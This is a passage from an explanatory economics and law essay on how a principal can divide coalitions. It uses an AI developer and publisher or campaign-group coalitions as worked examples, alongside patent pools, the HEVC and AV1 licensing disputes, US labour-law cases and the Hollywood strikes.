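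Those results hold when the principal can approach each agent only once. If it can come back, the agents can sometimes hold it off, but they must give in eventually. The more patient they are, the longer they can delay, with no upper limit. Even so, their payoff over the whole period stays clearly below what they would have had if nobody had ever signed. A delay is a modest gain for a coalition that wants money, but a coalition that wants a developer to test a particular model before release might be satisfied with a delay that lasts until the tests are done.

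### Which members get the most

The developer has to decide which members to pay well, even if the members are identical. Halac (2024), in *Contracting for Coordination*, gives an example in which a principal wants two people to act. Each loses 2 by acting alone and 1 if both act. If the principal pays each 1, both acting is an equilibrium, but so is both staying out. To ensure that both act, the principal pays one of them 2, which makes acting worthwhile whatever the other does. The other then needs only 1. The principal spends 3 in total, and two identical people get different pay.

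Chan (2025), in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, worked out the best order for a large class of such problems in which all offers are public. The principal ranks the agents and makes the first an offer worth accepting whatever the others do. Each later agent gets an offer worth accepting if everyone ranked earlier accepts. In problems that involve a public good or a public harm, the agents who care least about it come first, however much their own contribution matters. Chan also found that agents in a network should not get better offers just for being well connected, because they bring benefits to many others but also receive benefits from many, and the two effects cancel out.

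This suggests that a developer facing the five groups should start with the least committed. Suppose A and B value outside testing at $4 million each and the other three at $14 million each. The total is still $50 million, but the developer can now break the threat for certain with about $8 million. Chan's proof does not strictly cover this case, because it assumes that one agent's acceptance always makes another's more attractive or always makes it less so. Among the five groups, the first signature makes a second less attractive, but the second makes a third more attractive. Buying the two cheapest signatures is still the developer's best choice if it makes all its offers at once and wants to be certain.

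Size matters more if payment depends on success. Halac also describes a firm that raises money from two investors, one with twice as much capital as the other, and pays them only if its project succeeds, which is more likely the more they invest. The firm does best to promise the large investor a 15% return and the small one 10%. If the firm put the small investor first, it would have to promise that investor 30%, because the project would be unlikely to succeed with the small investor's money alone, and the total cost would be a quarter higher.

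Staff who might leave present a similar problem. When one skilled researcher resigns, the company's prospects worsen, and others may follow. In *Worker Runs*, Hoffmann and Vladimirov (2025) studied how a company can prevent this by combining fixed wages with pay that grows for those who stay when others leave, such as a bonus pool or shares that staff earn over time. If ten researchers share a $10 million pool, each gets $1 million, but if five leave, the rest get $2 million each. Hoffmann and Vladimirov found that the company can reduce the risk further by giving identical workers different mixtures of fixed wages and this kind of pay. A staff coalition that threatens to resign together therefore has to consider what its members would gain by staying behind.

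### When members can bargain back

So far, the developer has made each group a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Rasmusen and colleagues acknowledged that this assumption matters when the seller approaches customers in turn, because without it a pivotal customer could demand the entire monopoly profit.

Suppose each deal in the five-group example instead splits the gain equally, as in Nash's rule. If one group has already signed and only E is left, E's signature saves the developer $35 million and costs E $10 million, so an equal split gives E $22.5 million. Working backward, A gets about $5.6 million and B about $2.8 million, and their signatures end the threat. The developer pays about $8.4 million, which is much more than a token sum but far less than $35 million. The tactic would save the developer nothing only if every group could name its own price.

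Members also differ in how hard they bargain. Münster and Reisinger (2021), in *Sequencing Bilateral Negotiations with Externalities*, asked whom a principal (here, the developer) should approach first if two agents differ only in bargaining strength. If each agent's deal harms the other, as when a chatbot displays articles from two competing newspapers, the developer should start with the stronger one. When the developer names the terms, it has to compensate the first agent for the harm that agent expects from the second deal. A strong bargainer names the terms more often, and then the developer gets only its outside option, which does not depend on the harm. If the deals help each other, the developer often prefers to start with the weaker agent, as negotiation handbooks advise.

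### Public and secret offers

Paying A and B in full works only if the other groups can see the offers. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, found that such offers can succeed if they are public. They fail if each member sees only its own offer and holds passive beliefs, meaning that a member who gets a surprising offer assumes the others got the offers it expected them to get.

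Suppose everyone expects the developer to pay A and B just over $10 million each. The developer could secretly offer C $100,000 instead of paying B. C believes that A and B are signing and that the threat has already failed, so it takes the money. The developer gets its two signatures for about half the price. It would never stick to the original plan, and groups that think ahead would not expect it to.

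The plan also fails if C is more suspicious and holds wary beliefs, which Miklós-Thal and Shaffer considered in their 2015 slides. A member with wary beliefs who gets an odd offer works out which offers to the others would suit the principal best. The plan survives under some other beliefs, for instance if C assumes that everyone else got the same odd offer, but Miklós-Thal and Shaffer consider these unrealistic.

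Secrecy does not protect a coalition against tiny offers to everyone, though. If each group expects the others to sign, the developer already gets what it wants for almost nothing and has no reason to change its offers. This holds whatever the groups would believe on receiving an unexpected offer. Secrecy does stop the groups from reasoning backward from E to A. Rasmusen and colleagues point out that asking customers in turn is no different from asking them all at once if they do not know their place in the order or what earlier customers answered.

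A developer that wants to be sure of buying off selected members therefore has a reason to do it openly. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer suggest that a binding public announcement would make the plan work, and so might a clear rule about who qualifies for payment. For example, a developer could announce a paid partnership for every publisher above a certain size. Smaller publishers would learn from the announcement that their largest allies are about to leave, even though it may look like openness.

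Secrecy can also hurt a coalition by hiding the member who gives in. Breza, Kaur and Krishnaswamy, in *Coordination Without Organization*, tested this with real employers in 183 local labour markets in rural India. Despite high unemployment, only 1.8% of farm workers would take a job below the usual wage when other workers could see their choice, compared with 26% when the choice was hidden. These workers had no formal organisation, but their neighbours' opinion seems to have discouraged them from accepting less, much as an organisation would.

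A coalition should therefore want offers to be public if its members can punish defectors, as neighbours can by shaming them. Five organisations that hardly know each other may gain little from learning that two of them have taken the money, and the news may persuade the other three to give up.

### Talking, equal offers and meeting again

Rasmusen and colleagues thought exclusion unlikely where customers can easily talk to each other, since they would all prefer that nobody signed. They expected a seller to respond with "exploding" offers, which expire before the customers can consult each other. Talking does help the five groups against tiny offers to everyone, because they can agree on which of them will hold out. It helps much less against the other two methods. If A and B each have an offer worth more than the commitment, talking won't change their minds. If the developer asks the groups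 in turn, talking tells them nothing new, and they would need promises they could enforce.

Landeo and Spier (2009), in *Naked Exclusion*, tested this in an experiment on exclusive contracts between one seller and several buyers. When the seller had to make every buyer the same offer, letting the buyers talk to each other made exclusion less likely and led sellers to offer more. When sellers could make different offers, they responded to buyers' talking with divide-and-conquer offers. Among buyers who could talk, exclusion was more likely if the seller could make them different offers. According to the working-paper version, the buyers' messages were not binding, so a buyer who had promised to refuse could still accept.

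Equal treatment makes it expensive for the developer to be certain that the groups will sign. If it had to offer all five groups the same amount, it would need to pay each of them just over $10 million, and it would not spend $50 million to save $35 million. It could still try tiny equal offers, but groups that talk to each other can defeat those. Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, studied two bans on a principal, one on offering different contracts to different agents and one on steering the agents towards the outcome it prefers. Both bans reduce the number of deals when agents become keener to sign as more others sign, but change little when agents become less keen. Both typically reduce the overall loss. Members who cannot get a law to impose equal treatment can try to write it into their own agreement.

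A developer can also divide a coalition without paying its members. *Divide and Conquer* (Posner, Spier and Vermeule, 2010) uses the stag hunt and an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma to classify divisive tactics, including bribing members, sabotaging their communication and penalising those who cooperate. A penalty can be cheaper than a bribe. If the developer could credibly threaten A and B with just over $10 million in legal costs for staying in the campaign, both would leave, and the developer would never have to carry out the threat.

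Repeated bargaining helps the members, because a group that takes the money today may need the others tomorrow. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each of the two publishers earns $4 million a round if both hold, $2 million if both settle, and $5 million if it settles alone. Suppose there is some chance of another round after each one, and each publisher holds until the other settles, then settles every time. Holding earns more than settling alone if the chance of another round is above one third. If the developer adds $2 million for whoever settles alone, that chance has to be above 60%. If the chance is 90%, the developer has to add more than $17 million to make settling alone worth more than holding.

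This protects some coalitions much better than others. Newspapers in the same country and researchers in the same laboratory can expect to need each other again. Groups that come together for a single ballot measure may not, and an employee who has decided to leave the industry has little to fear from former colleagues.

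## Holdouts and patent pools

In most of the examples so far, each signature made refusing less attractive to the remaining members. The struggling company's creditors had the opposite problem, since each wanted to stay out while the rest signed. A joint deal that would leave everyone better off may then never take effect.

### The shareholder who does not sell

Grossman and Hart (1980), in *Takeover Bids, the Free-Rider Problem, and the Theory of the Corporation*, found the holdout problem in company takeovers. They showed that when a company is badly run and its shares are spread among many owners, those shareholders can make it unprofitable for an outside buyer, or "raider", to take it over and improve it. People had commonly thought that a raider would take over such a company and profit from improving it.

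Suppose a company has a million shareholders, each holding one share worth $10. A raider could make the shares worth $15 by running the company better. It offers $13 per share, on condition that more than half the shareholders accept. If the bid succeeds and a shareholder hasn't sold, she has a share worth $15, while those who sold have $13. If it fails, she has a $10 share whether or not she agreed to sell. Her share almost certainly won't decide the outcome, so she does better to keep it. Everyone else reasons the same way, and the bid fails. The raider could offer $15, but it would then earn nothing on the shares it bought and lose the cost of making the bid.

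Investors who press for changes without buying the company face a similar problem. *Activism and Takeovers* explains that passive shareholders gain from the campaign without paying for it.

Grossman and Hart propose that the company's charter penalize shareholders who refuse the offer. The charter could let a successful raider sell itself some of the company's assets cheaply. If this cost the remaining shareholders $3 a share, those who refused would end up with $12 a share, so the $13 offer would succeed.

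The argument fails when each holder is pivotal. Suppose five investors each own a fifth of the company, a stake worth $10 million now and $15 million under better management. The raider offers $13 million for each stake and will go ahead only if all five accept. An investor who refuses keeps a stake worth $10 million, so all five sell. If the raider needs only three stakes, three investors may still sell because each knows that the bid depends on them, while the other two keep stakes worth $15 million. The same could in theory happen with a million small shareholders, but just over half a million of them would each have to believe that her own share was decisive.

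Needing every signature creates a different problem if the holders can bargain. Suppose four investors have agreed to sell for $13 million each, and the raider still needs the fifth. The whole company would be worth $75 million to the raider, which has promised to pay $52 million. If the raider and the fifth investor split the gain from agreement equally, the investor gets $16.5 million, more than the stake would be worth even under better management. The fifth investor can hold out for this price because the deal cannot go through without it, whereas small shareholders stay out because the deal will go through without them.

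### How royalties add up

Patent owners can face both temptations. A smartphone or a car with a mobile connection uses thousands of patents. Many are standard-essential, which means that nobody can follow a technical standard such as 5G without using them. These patents are complements, so an owner who raises its royalty makes the finished product more expensive, which reduces sales and the other owners' income. The owner has no reason to care about their loss. The French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot described this problem in 1838, using the example of copper and zinc producers who sell to brass makers. Patent lawyers call it royalty stacking.

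Five companies might each own one patent needed in every video player. Manufacturers would add the royalties to the price. They would sell 120 million players if the patents were free, and 10 million fewer for every dollar of royalty per player. One company that owned all five patents would charge $6 a player and earn $360 million. Five separate owners would each charge $2, because at that rate none could earn more by changing only its own royalty. Their royalties would total $10 a player, and together they would earn only $200 million.

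A patent pool solves this by licensing the owners' patents as one package, for one royalty that they share. In this example, manufacturers pay $6 instead of $10, and each owner earns $72 million instead of $40 million. But an owner can earn even more by staying out while the other four form the pool.

| Who sets the royalties | Total royalty per player | Players sold (million) | Each pool member earns ($ million) | Each owner outside earns ($ million) |
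|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate owners | $10 | 20 | – | 40 |
| Pool of five | $6 | 60 | 72 | – |
| Pool of four, one outside | $8 | 40 | 40 | 160 |
| Pool of three, two outside | $9 | 30 | 30 | 90 |

The outsider earns $160 million because the pool of four charges $4, instead of the $8 its members would have charged in total without it. Sales double, and the outsider can double its own royalty. The four members earn no more than they would without a pool, and if one of them leaves too, the other three earn less.

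The owners can prevent this with a participation threshold, a rule that the pool takes effect only if a set share of eligible owners join. If the pool needs all five, an owner who refuses gets $40 million instead of $72 million. The threshold also makes the last owner to sign as powerful as the fifth investor. If that owner takes half the gain from the pool and the other four share the rest equally, it gets $120 million and they get $60 million each.

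Standards bodies try to limit such demands by requiring owners of essential patents to license them on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms, and courts can decide what is fair. WilmerHale's *FRAND Quarterly* (2026) describes a dispute over what the phone maker Samsung owed its competitor ZTE. A Munich court assumed that royalties for all cellular patents should total 8% of an average phone's price of $170. ZTE's share of those patents was 5.7%, which gave it about $0.77 a phone before adjustments. An owner that gets a fixed share of a fixed total gains nothing by staying out of a pool. But the court cited no evidence for the 8%, and it set the debt at $640 million when an English court had just set it at $392 million. An owner that can choose its court may therefore still gain by holding out. In the same year, the UK Supreme Court confirmed that companies seeking a licence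 can also challenge a pool's rates.

### Telling a harmless pool from a harmful one

A pool of substitutes harms buyers. If any one of five video technologies would do, their owners would have to compete for customers, but a pool would let them stop. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 101* (2026), which explain how European competition law applies to technology licences, treat a pool made up mainly of substitutes as a price-fixing cartel.

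A competition authority may not know whether a patent pool raises or reduces welfare, the total gain to buyers and sellers. Lerner and Tirole (2004), in *Efficient Patent Pools*, showed that requiring members to stay free to license their patents separately changes the outcome if and only if the pool would otherwise have reduced welfare.

When the patents are substitutes, a member can license its own patent for slightly less than the pool's price and win all the customers. The other members respond, and the price falls back towards its level before the pool. When the patents are complements, a buyer needs all of them, so a cheap licence to one cannot replace the package. Buying all the licences separately would cost more, because the royalties would stack. Members of a harmless pool therefore lose nothing by accepting a requirement to allow independent licensing, and the authority has reason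 to be suspicious of a pool that resists it.

Real pools roughly fit the theory. In *The Design of Patent Pools*, Lerner, Strojwas and Tirole (2005) examined 63 pools, fewer than half of which let members license their patents separately. They predicted that pools of complementary patents would be more likely to allow this, and the licensing terms were consistent with that prediction.

The European Commission is more sceptical. It argues that freedom to license separately does not make a pool of substitute patents acceptable, because members have little incentive to undercut a pool that earns them all more money. It prefers pools to admit only essential patents, ideally with independent experts deciding which patents qualify. Its guidelines presume such a pool lawful, whatever its market share, if it meets several other conditions, including that members license their patents to the pool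 non-exclusively so they can still license them to others. The patent news site ip fray, in *New EU Technology Transfer Guidelines take unclear positions on collective patent licensing* (2026), objects that a voluntary pool of essential patents cannot hurt anyone, because manufacturers need all the patents anyway and can still go to each owner if they dislike the pool's terms.

News publishers are mostly substitutes for one another as sources of training data, so a rule that protects buyers from a cartel would remove much of the power the publishers hope to gain by bargaining together. If a coalition allows separate sales, as SPUR does, a developer that dislikes the joint terms can approach the members one by one.

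### Which owners join

Early theories of patent pools mostly assumed that every eligible owner would join. In *To join or not to join*, Layne-Farrar and Lerner (2011) examined which owners actually do, using nine large pools, including ones for the MPEG video standards and for Bluetooth. For most voluntary groups, nobody can list the parties that could have joined but didn't. A technical standard makes such a list much easier to compile because it shows which patents a pool could include.

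Companies that both own patents and make products were more likely to join a pool than companies that only own patents. A manufacturer in a pool receives a share of the royalties and pays less in total royalties on its own products. A company that only sells licences has less to lose if royalties stack, so it has more reason to license its patents outside the pool.

How a pool divides its royalties can also affect whether patent owners accept its terms. Some of the nine pools paid members by the number of patents they contributed, some paid by the patents' value, and some charged no royalties. Members whose contributions had similar value were more likely to accept payment by number. An owner of a few very valuable patents has good reason to refuse it. If the pool of five earned its $360 million from 100 patents, the owner of five of them would get $18 million by number, even if those five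 accounted for a third of the technology's value.

A coalition of publishers would have the same argument over whether to divide a developer's payment by number of articles, by readership or equally. Members whose work is worth much more than the formula pays them are the most likely to leave, and they are often the ones the developer most wants to sign.

### One video standard with one pool, another with three

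MPEG-2, the video standard behind DVDs and early digital television, had one dominant pool. According to *From Patent Thickets to Patent Networks* (2014), the pool had 27 licensors and about 1,384 licensees. HEVC, a later standard, compresses video much more tightly and made it practical to stream films in very high resolution. Its patent owners split into three pools, and some joined none.

Managing IP's *Patent pool pricing doubts delayed HD video tech rollout says general counsel* describes three pools of HEVC patents. The first, run by MPEG LA, announced its terms in 2014 for the patents of 23 companies. It charged $0.20 a device after the first 100,000, up to $25 million a year. HEVC Advance, founded in 2015 by Dolby, Philips and others, initially asked for up to $2.60 a device, thirteen times MPEG LA's rate, plus 0.5% of the revenue from HEVC video services. The third pool, Velos Media,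 still had not published its terms by May 2018. To be safe from infringement claims, a manufacturer needed licences from all three pools and from the patent owners who had not joined one.

The general counsel of a large media company told Managing IP that his firm and most of the big studios delayed releasing films in the new format because they did not know what it would cost. He is a single anonymous source from a company that had to pay, but the delay he describes fits the royalty example, in which three separate sellers charge $9 a player and sell half as many as a single pool would.

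A holdout can charge no more than it would cost the other side to do without it. Companies that used HEVC, including Google, Netflix, Amazon and Apple, developed a rival format, AV1, and released it for free. HEVC Advance cut its maximum rate to $2.03 after complaints, and some in the industry said AV1 had put it under pressure.

In December 2025 Access Advance, which runs the HEVC Advance pool, bought control of the rival programme that had grown out of MPEG LA's. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that patent owners such as Fujitsu and Dolby belonged to both pools and faced duplicated governance and conflicts of strategy. Access Advance's chief executive told ip fray, in *Access Advance acquires Via Licensing Alliance's HEVC, VVC patent pools* (2025), that he wanted a single combined pool within a year. He expected manufacturers to pay less and patent owners to earn more, as in the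 royalty example.

AV1 then had holdouts too. Its developers had promised not to charge for their patents, but other companies had made no such promise, and some began suing manufacturers. In August 2026, Access Advance (2026) proposed a pool for patents not covered by the developers' royalty-free commitments. Companies that had spent years avoiding the HEVC patents could now face royalties on AV1.

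### When the users of patents bargain together

Patent users can also organise by forming a licensing negotiation group, in which companies that need the same patents negotiate the terms jointly. The best-known attempt is the Automotive Licensing Negotiation Group, planned by BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and the industrial company Thyssenkrupp. AI developers could negotiate jointly with publishers in the same way, which would stop publishers from playing one developer off against another.

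Germany's competition authority decided in 2024 to tolerate the carmakers' plan. The Bundeskartellamt's *BMW, Mercedes, Thyssenkrupp and VW can negotiate jointly* (2024) explains that the group would account for less than 15% of demand for general mobile patents, because phone makers and many others need them too. The members' combined share of some car markets was above 15%, but licences for these patents usually make up less than 1% of a vehicle's cost, so sharing that cost would do little to help the members coordinate their car prices. The authority required that patent owners be free to negotiate with each carmaker separately, that car suppliers be able to join, and that members exchange only the information they need. The group must also notify the authority before it negotiates over technologies specific to cars, where its share of demand could be much higher.

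The European Commission gave the carmakers similar guidance in 2025 and included negotiation groups in its 2026 guidelines. Groups do not get the automatic exemption that covers many ordinary technology licences, so each is judged on its own facts. The guidelines distinguish a group from a buyers' cartel partly by its openness. A group should tell patent owners that it negotiates for its members and who they are, and put its rules in writing. In most cases the Commission does not expect a problem if the members' combined share is at most 15%, both of demand for the technology and of sales in the markets where they compete.

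The rules on separate deals are especially relevant to other coalitions. A group is more likely to break competition law if it restricts its members' freedom to negotiate alone or coerces a patent owner into joint talks. But the group and the owner may agree that the owner will not negotiate with individual members during the joint talks, and that members must accept whatever terms the group obtains. Such a temporary ban on separate deals requires the other side's consent, and a developer that expects to gain by dividing a coalition would have little reason to agree.

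The guidelines also say a group generally doesn't need to forbid a patent owner from giving outsiders better terms. Such a ban could protect the group from companies that stay out and negotiate a lower price.

American officials take a harsher view. MLex (2026) reported that the US Justice Department was investigating the four companies over possible collusion. One of its senior officials had called such joint initiatives "buyer cartels". A Fortune (2026) opinion piece agreed, arguing that the carmakers want to become the only European buyer to push down what they pay. Linsey McCallum, a senior European official, replied that she found it "hard to equate joint purchasing to a buyers cartel", according to MLex's *German carmakers' cooperation on licensing backed by EU antitrust official*.

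BMW told MLex that the group "has never been implemented", so nobody knows how much such a group would save its members or whether some would leave for separate deals.

### Who could hold out against an AI developer

A party can hold out successfully against an AI developer only if the developer needs its consent and cannot get the same thing elsewhere. The attorneys general of Delaware and California came close to this position in 2025, when OpenAI needed both of them not to oppose its restructuring. OpenAI could not replace either official, and an agreement with one would have been much less useful without the other. Each could have waited for the other to settle and then asked for more, but they worked together on the review, which reduced the risk that their separate demands would together exceed what OpenAI would accept. Their power was limited because they could only have asked a court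 to block the plan, and the court might have refused.

A company could also hold out if it alone controlled something a developer needs, such as an essential chip or a patent that engineers cannot work around. The developer could build a substitute, as technology companies did with the AV1 video codec, but that would take years and a lot of money. The supplier could charge a great deal in the meantime, though a very high price would also persuade developers to start looking for a replacement.

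A publisher could also be in this position, but only if a court would order a developer to withdraw a whole model at the publisher's request. The publisher's articles alone would not give it that power, since a developer can train without them.

Campaign groups are even weaker holdouts, since a developer does not need their permission to let outsiders test its models. It may pay some of them to stop campaigning, but not those whose signatures it no longer needs. A developer can also replace most employees one at a time. A researcher with rare skills might be an exception until the developer hires or trains someone else.

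## How labour law and unions deal with separate deals

An employer that can replace or buy off its staff one at a time has the same advantage that the developer had over the five campaign groups. In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 took much of that advantage away. Under the Act, a unit of workers (a group with similar jobs and interests) can vote on whether a union should represent them. If a majority votes yes, the union becomes the exclusive representative of everyone in the unit, including those who voted no. The employer must then bargain with the union over pay, hours and working conditions, and may not bargain over them with anyone else.

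A secret ballot helps with the stag hunt because a worker who votes for a union risks very little, unlike an engineer who walks out alone. Her vote has no effect unless a majority agrees with her. Exclusive representation then deals with the prisoner's dilemma. If the law forbade the developer to pay extra to a publisher that settled alone, neither of the two publishers would gain by settling alone.

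### Contracts with three workers in four

From 1937 the J.I. Case Company offered each employee at its plant in Rock Island, Illinois, an individual one-year contract, and about 75% of them signed. In 1941 a union asked for recognition and won an election. The company refused to bargain over anything the individual contracts covered until those contracts expired. Nobody claimed that it had forced workers to sign, but in *J.I. Case Co. v. NLRB* (1944) the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that it had to bargain anyway. Under the ruling, an employer cannot use individual contracts to delay collective bargaining or to make workers give up in advance what a union later wins for them.

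The company's side argued that some workers might do better on their own. Justice Robert Jackson answered that a raise for one person always creates the suspicion that the employer is paying it "at the long range expense of the group as a whole". The developer's offers to groups A and B fit his description, since C, D and E bore the loss.

Jackson's reasoning still allowed stronger workers to earn more, since a union and an employer may agree only on minimum pay and let individuals negotiate for more. In Hollywood, union contracts set minimum rates, and stars negotiate far higher fees for themselves. Publishers could also set a floor price below which no member would license its articles. A newspaper whose articles are worth more than the floor could then earn more without leaving the coalition.

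### Raises for leaving the union

At Medo Photo Supply, a New York company, the employees themselves proposed the separate deal. Eighteen of the 26 workers in its shipping and receiving department had chosen a union, and the company agreed to start talks on 9 June 1941. Two days before the talks were due to start, twelve of them told the manager that all eighteen would give up the union if the company raised their pay. The company granted most of what they asked, and they left the union. Its lawyer then refused to negotiate, saying the union seemed to have lost its majority.

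In *Medo Photo Supply Corp. v. Labor Board* (1944), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the company for direct dealing, which means bypassing the union employees have chosen and bargaining with them directly. The Court held that an employer's duty to bargain with the union includes "the negative duty to treat with no other". This applied even though the workers had suggested the deal, and the company could not rely on the union's loss of support because it had paid for that loss.

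A dissenting justice thought the company had merely tried to meet its employees' wishes. The eighteen did want a raise, and they got one. But if the law allowed such deals, any employer could grant one raise when a union appeared and then delay the next. The employer would not need to win over every worker. At Medo, losing five of the eighteen would have left the union with 13 of the 26 workers, one short of a majority.

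The ruling restricted only the employer, but unions can penalize members who break ranks. In 1967 the Supreme Court let two local unions fine members who had crossed a picket line. The two publishers could similarly agree by contract to a fine for whichever of them settled alone.

### What the minority gives up

Exclusive representation also binds workers who think the union is failing them. In 1968 a group of employees at the Emporium, a San Francisco department store, complained to their union that the store discriminated by race in assignments and promotions. The union investigated, agreed and began the grievance procedure in its contract, which could end in binding arbitration. Some of the employees thought this procedure could not deal with storewide discrimination, and four refused to testify. The store fired two of the four, James Hollins and Tom Hawkins, after they picketed it with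 others, called for a boycott and demanded to bargain with the company's president.

In *Emporium Capwell Co. v. Western Addition Community Organization* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court held by eight votes to one that the National Labor Relations Act did not protect dissident employees who tried to bargain separately from their union. Thurgood Marshall, who had spent much of his career as a lawyer fighting racial segregation, wrote the majority opinion. He argued that if several minority groups bargained separately, they would compete for a limited number of promotions and be set against one another, even if the employer had no wish "to divide and overcome them". The dissidents had already weakened the union's case by withholding their testimony, without which the union's lawyer had advised that it would be difficult to win in arbitration.

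Marshall listed the protections that minorities keep. Workers in a unit must have enough in common, federal law requires unions to give dissenting members a voice, and the union has a legal duty to represent everyone fairly. Hollins and Hawkins could still use civil rights law. Douglas, the only dissenter in *Emporium Capwell Co. v. Western Addition Community Organization*, wrote that the decision made workers like them "prisoners of the Union", and that an employee who sues a union for unfair representation faces a heavy burden. His objection is weaker at the Emporium, where the union had taken up the complaint, than it would be in a workplace where the union ignored one.

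Because the union must represent the whole unit, workers can benefit from its contract without paying for it. To deal with this free riding, Illinois required public employees who did not join the union to pay an "agency fee" of about 78% of full dues. Mark Janus, a child support specialist, paid $44.58 a month. In *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the fee violated his freedom of speech because it made him pay for bargaining positions he opposed. The ruling covers government employees throughout the United States.

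According to The Intercept (2018), unions argued that the law obliges them to represent everyone and that the fee prevented free riding. Justice Samuel Alito answered in the majority opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, that unions accept this duty in return for the power of being the only representative. He added that unions already represented millions of workers in the federal government and in 28 states that banned the fees. That is good evidence that unions can survive without the fees, but it doesn't show that they bargain as strongly. Education Week's *What the Supreme Court Justices Say* (2018) predicted that teachers' unions would lose a lot of revenue and members.

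Janus objected to the union's demands, so "free rider" may be the wrong term for him. Payroll records, though, would not have distinguished him from a colleague who wanted the raise but preferred not to pay for it.

### Striking one employer at a time

Unions can also divide employers by whipsawing, which means striking the members of an employers' association one after another. Suppose each of three carmakers would lose $300 million in sales during a month's closure. If all three close together, perhaps half of their customers wait and buy later, so each company loses only $150 million. If one closes alone, its customers go to the other two and it loses the full $300 million. The union also has to support only a third of the workers. With twice as much to lose, the closed company has more reason to settle, and when it does, the union can move on to the next.

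Eight linen suppliers in Buffalo, New York, had bargained jointly with their truck drivers' union for about 13 years when the union struck one of them, Frontier Linen Supply, on 26 May 1953. The other seven laid off their own drivers the next day. A week later all eight companies signed a new contract. In *Buffalo Linen* (1957), the U.S. Supreme Court held that employers may use a temporary lockout to defend group bargaining when a union strikes one member of the group.

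The lockout kept Frontier from losing customers to its partners and left the union with drivers out of work at all eight companies. But the other seven companies had to give up a week's business to keep Frontier from settling alone. A coalition of publishers would do something similar if one member's talks with a developer broke down and the others withdrew their articles until that member got an acceptable offer.

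### The writers' strike of 2007–08

Hollywood unions have split employers by using interim agreements, contracts that individual companies sign during a strike and that last until the whole industry settles. The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, went on strike on 5 November 2007, largely over pay for work shown online. The big studios bargained jointly through the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers. After talks between the alliance and the guild collapsed on 7 December, the guild approached companies individually.

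Worldwide Pants, which produced David Letterman's late-night show, was the first to sign. According to the Los Angeles Times' *WGA releases details on Letterman pact* (2008), it accepted the terms that the guild had been ready to offer the studios, including payments for reuse on the internet. Letterman went back on air on 2 January with his writers, while Jay Leno and other rivals returned without theirs. According to World Screen's *Writers Guild Seeks Further Individual Deals with Studios*, the guild reasoned that companies that signed would gain an advantage over those that did not, and that their signing would show the demands were affordable. In a letter to members, one of the guild's two presidents wrote that each deal "helps divide the conglomerates", according to Next TV's *WGA Strikes Media Rights Capital Deal*.

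The guild did not sign with everyone who asked. According to CBR's *WGA Strike*, the producers of the Golden Globes requested the same terms as Letterman so that NBC could broadcast the awards. The guild refused, actors would not cross the picket line, and NBC showed an hour-long press conference instead. The Letterman deal had given CBS, which aired his show, an advantage over the other networks. A Golden Globes deal would have let NBC keep a valuable evening of programming during the strike.

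By late January at least nine companies had signed, including Lionsgate and United Artists, but none of the conglomerates that owned the largest studios had. A guild member writing on the blog News From ME had doubted that the tactic would achieve much. In earlier strikes the studios had pressed independent producers not to sign, and had usually succeeded. Some writers who were still picketing also resented colleagues who were back at work.

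The studios made their own separate deal with the Directors Guild on 17 January 2008. This was pattern bargaining, in which the first contract in an industry becomes the model for the others. In 1985 the directors had been first to accept the studios' terms for home video, and a Writers Guild board member told CBR that this had forced the writers and actors to accept the same "terrible" deal for 20 years. This time the writers were already on strike when the directors settled, which probably got the directors a better and faster deal, according to the trade publication Below the Line. It expected parts of that deal to become the basis for new talks with the writers.

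The strike ended on 12 February. In *How the Web Was Won*, the Writers Guild of America credits the contract with better payments for streaming and a right to inspect the studios' online deals. Nobody can say how much of this came from the interim agreements, because the directors' deal changed the talks only weeks later.

### The actors' strike of 2023

SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, used interim agreements on a much larger scale when it went on strike against the same alliance of studios on 14 July 2023. An independent producer could keep filming if it accepted every term of the union's last offer to the studios. According to SAG-AFTRA (2023), the terms included an 11% raise in the first year and protections against the use of artificial intelligence. More than 750 productions applied for an agreement.

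Under the agreement, once the union settled with the studios, the new contract would replace the interim terms for any work still to come. This works as a most-favoured-nation clause, which gives an early settler any better terms the other side later grants to someone else. It made signing cheap, because a producer would pay the higher rates only until the strike ended. It also made each signature weaker evidence that the union's demands were reasonable, because a producer that can afford an 11% raise on one film has not shown that a studio can afford it on everything for three years.

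Although the film *G20* had permission to continue during the strike, the actor Viola Davis stopped work on it because she thought filming would be wrong. The comedian Sarah Silverman accused colleagues who worked on such films of "scabbing". She told followers that the strike's power came from stopping work, and that independent producers aimed to sell their films to streaming companies. The Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA waivers under scrutiny* (2023) reported that Amazon, one of the companies on strike notice, was due to distribute *G20*.

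SAG-AFTRA replied that the agreements let actors and crews pay their rent and put competitive pressure on the studios, and that they would shorten the strike. It was confident that studios could not profitably distribute the films before an industry-wide settlement, because the interim terms included a share of streaming revenue.

In terms of Nash's formula, the two sides disagree about how the agreements affect outside options. Actors who can work elsewhere have a better outside option, so they can hold out longer. The studios' outside option gets worse if independent companies release films while the studios cannot, but it improves if the studios can buy those films to fill their own schedules. Silverman's objection is therefore strong if finished films reach the studios during the strike and weak if the revenue share prevents this. At the request of the Writers Guild, which was also on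 strike, the union stopped granting agreements for American productions that the guild's contract covered.

The strike ended on 9 November. *SAG-AFTRA leadership reveals details of new contract* (Kay, 2023) lists minimum pay rises of 7%, 4% and 3.5%, a requirement of consent and payment for digital replicas of performers, and a streaming bonus worth $120 million over three years. The first two raises add up to about 11.3%, so actors working for the studios had to wait for the second raise to get roughly what producers who had signed interim agreements paid from the start. The actors' first-year raise did beat the 5% that the directors and writers had both accepted. But the actors also settled last, when the studios were desperate to resume filming, and that may explain the difference better than the interim agreements do.

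### Ford settles first

For decades the United Auto Workers had chosen one of Detroit's three carmakers as a target, settled with it and then demanded the same terms from the other two, a practice known as pattern bargaining. In 2023 the union instead struck all three at once, starting on 15 September with one plant each at Ford, General Motors and Stellantis, the owner of Chrysler, and adding more as the talks went on.

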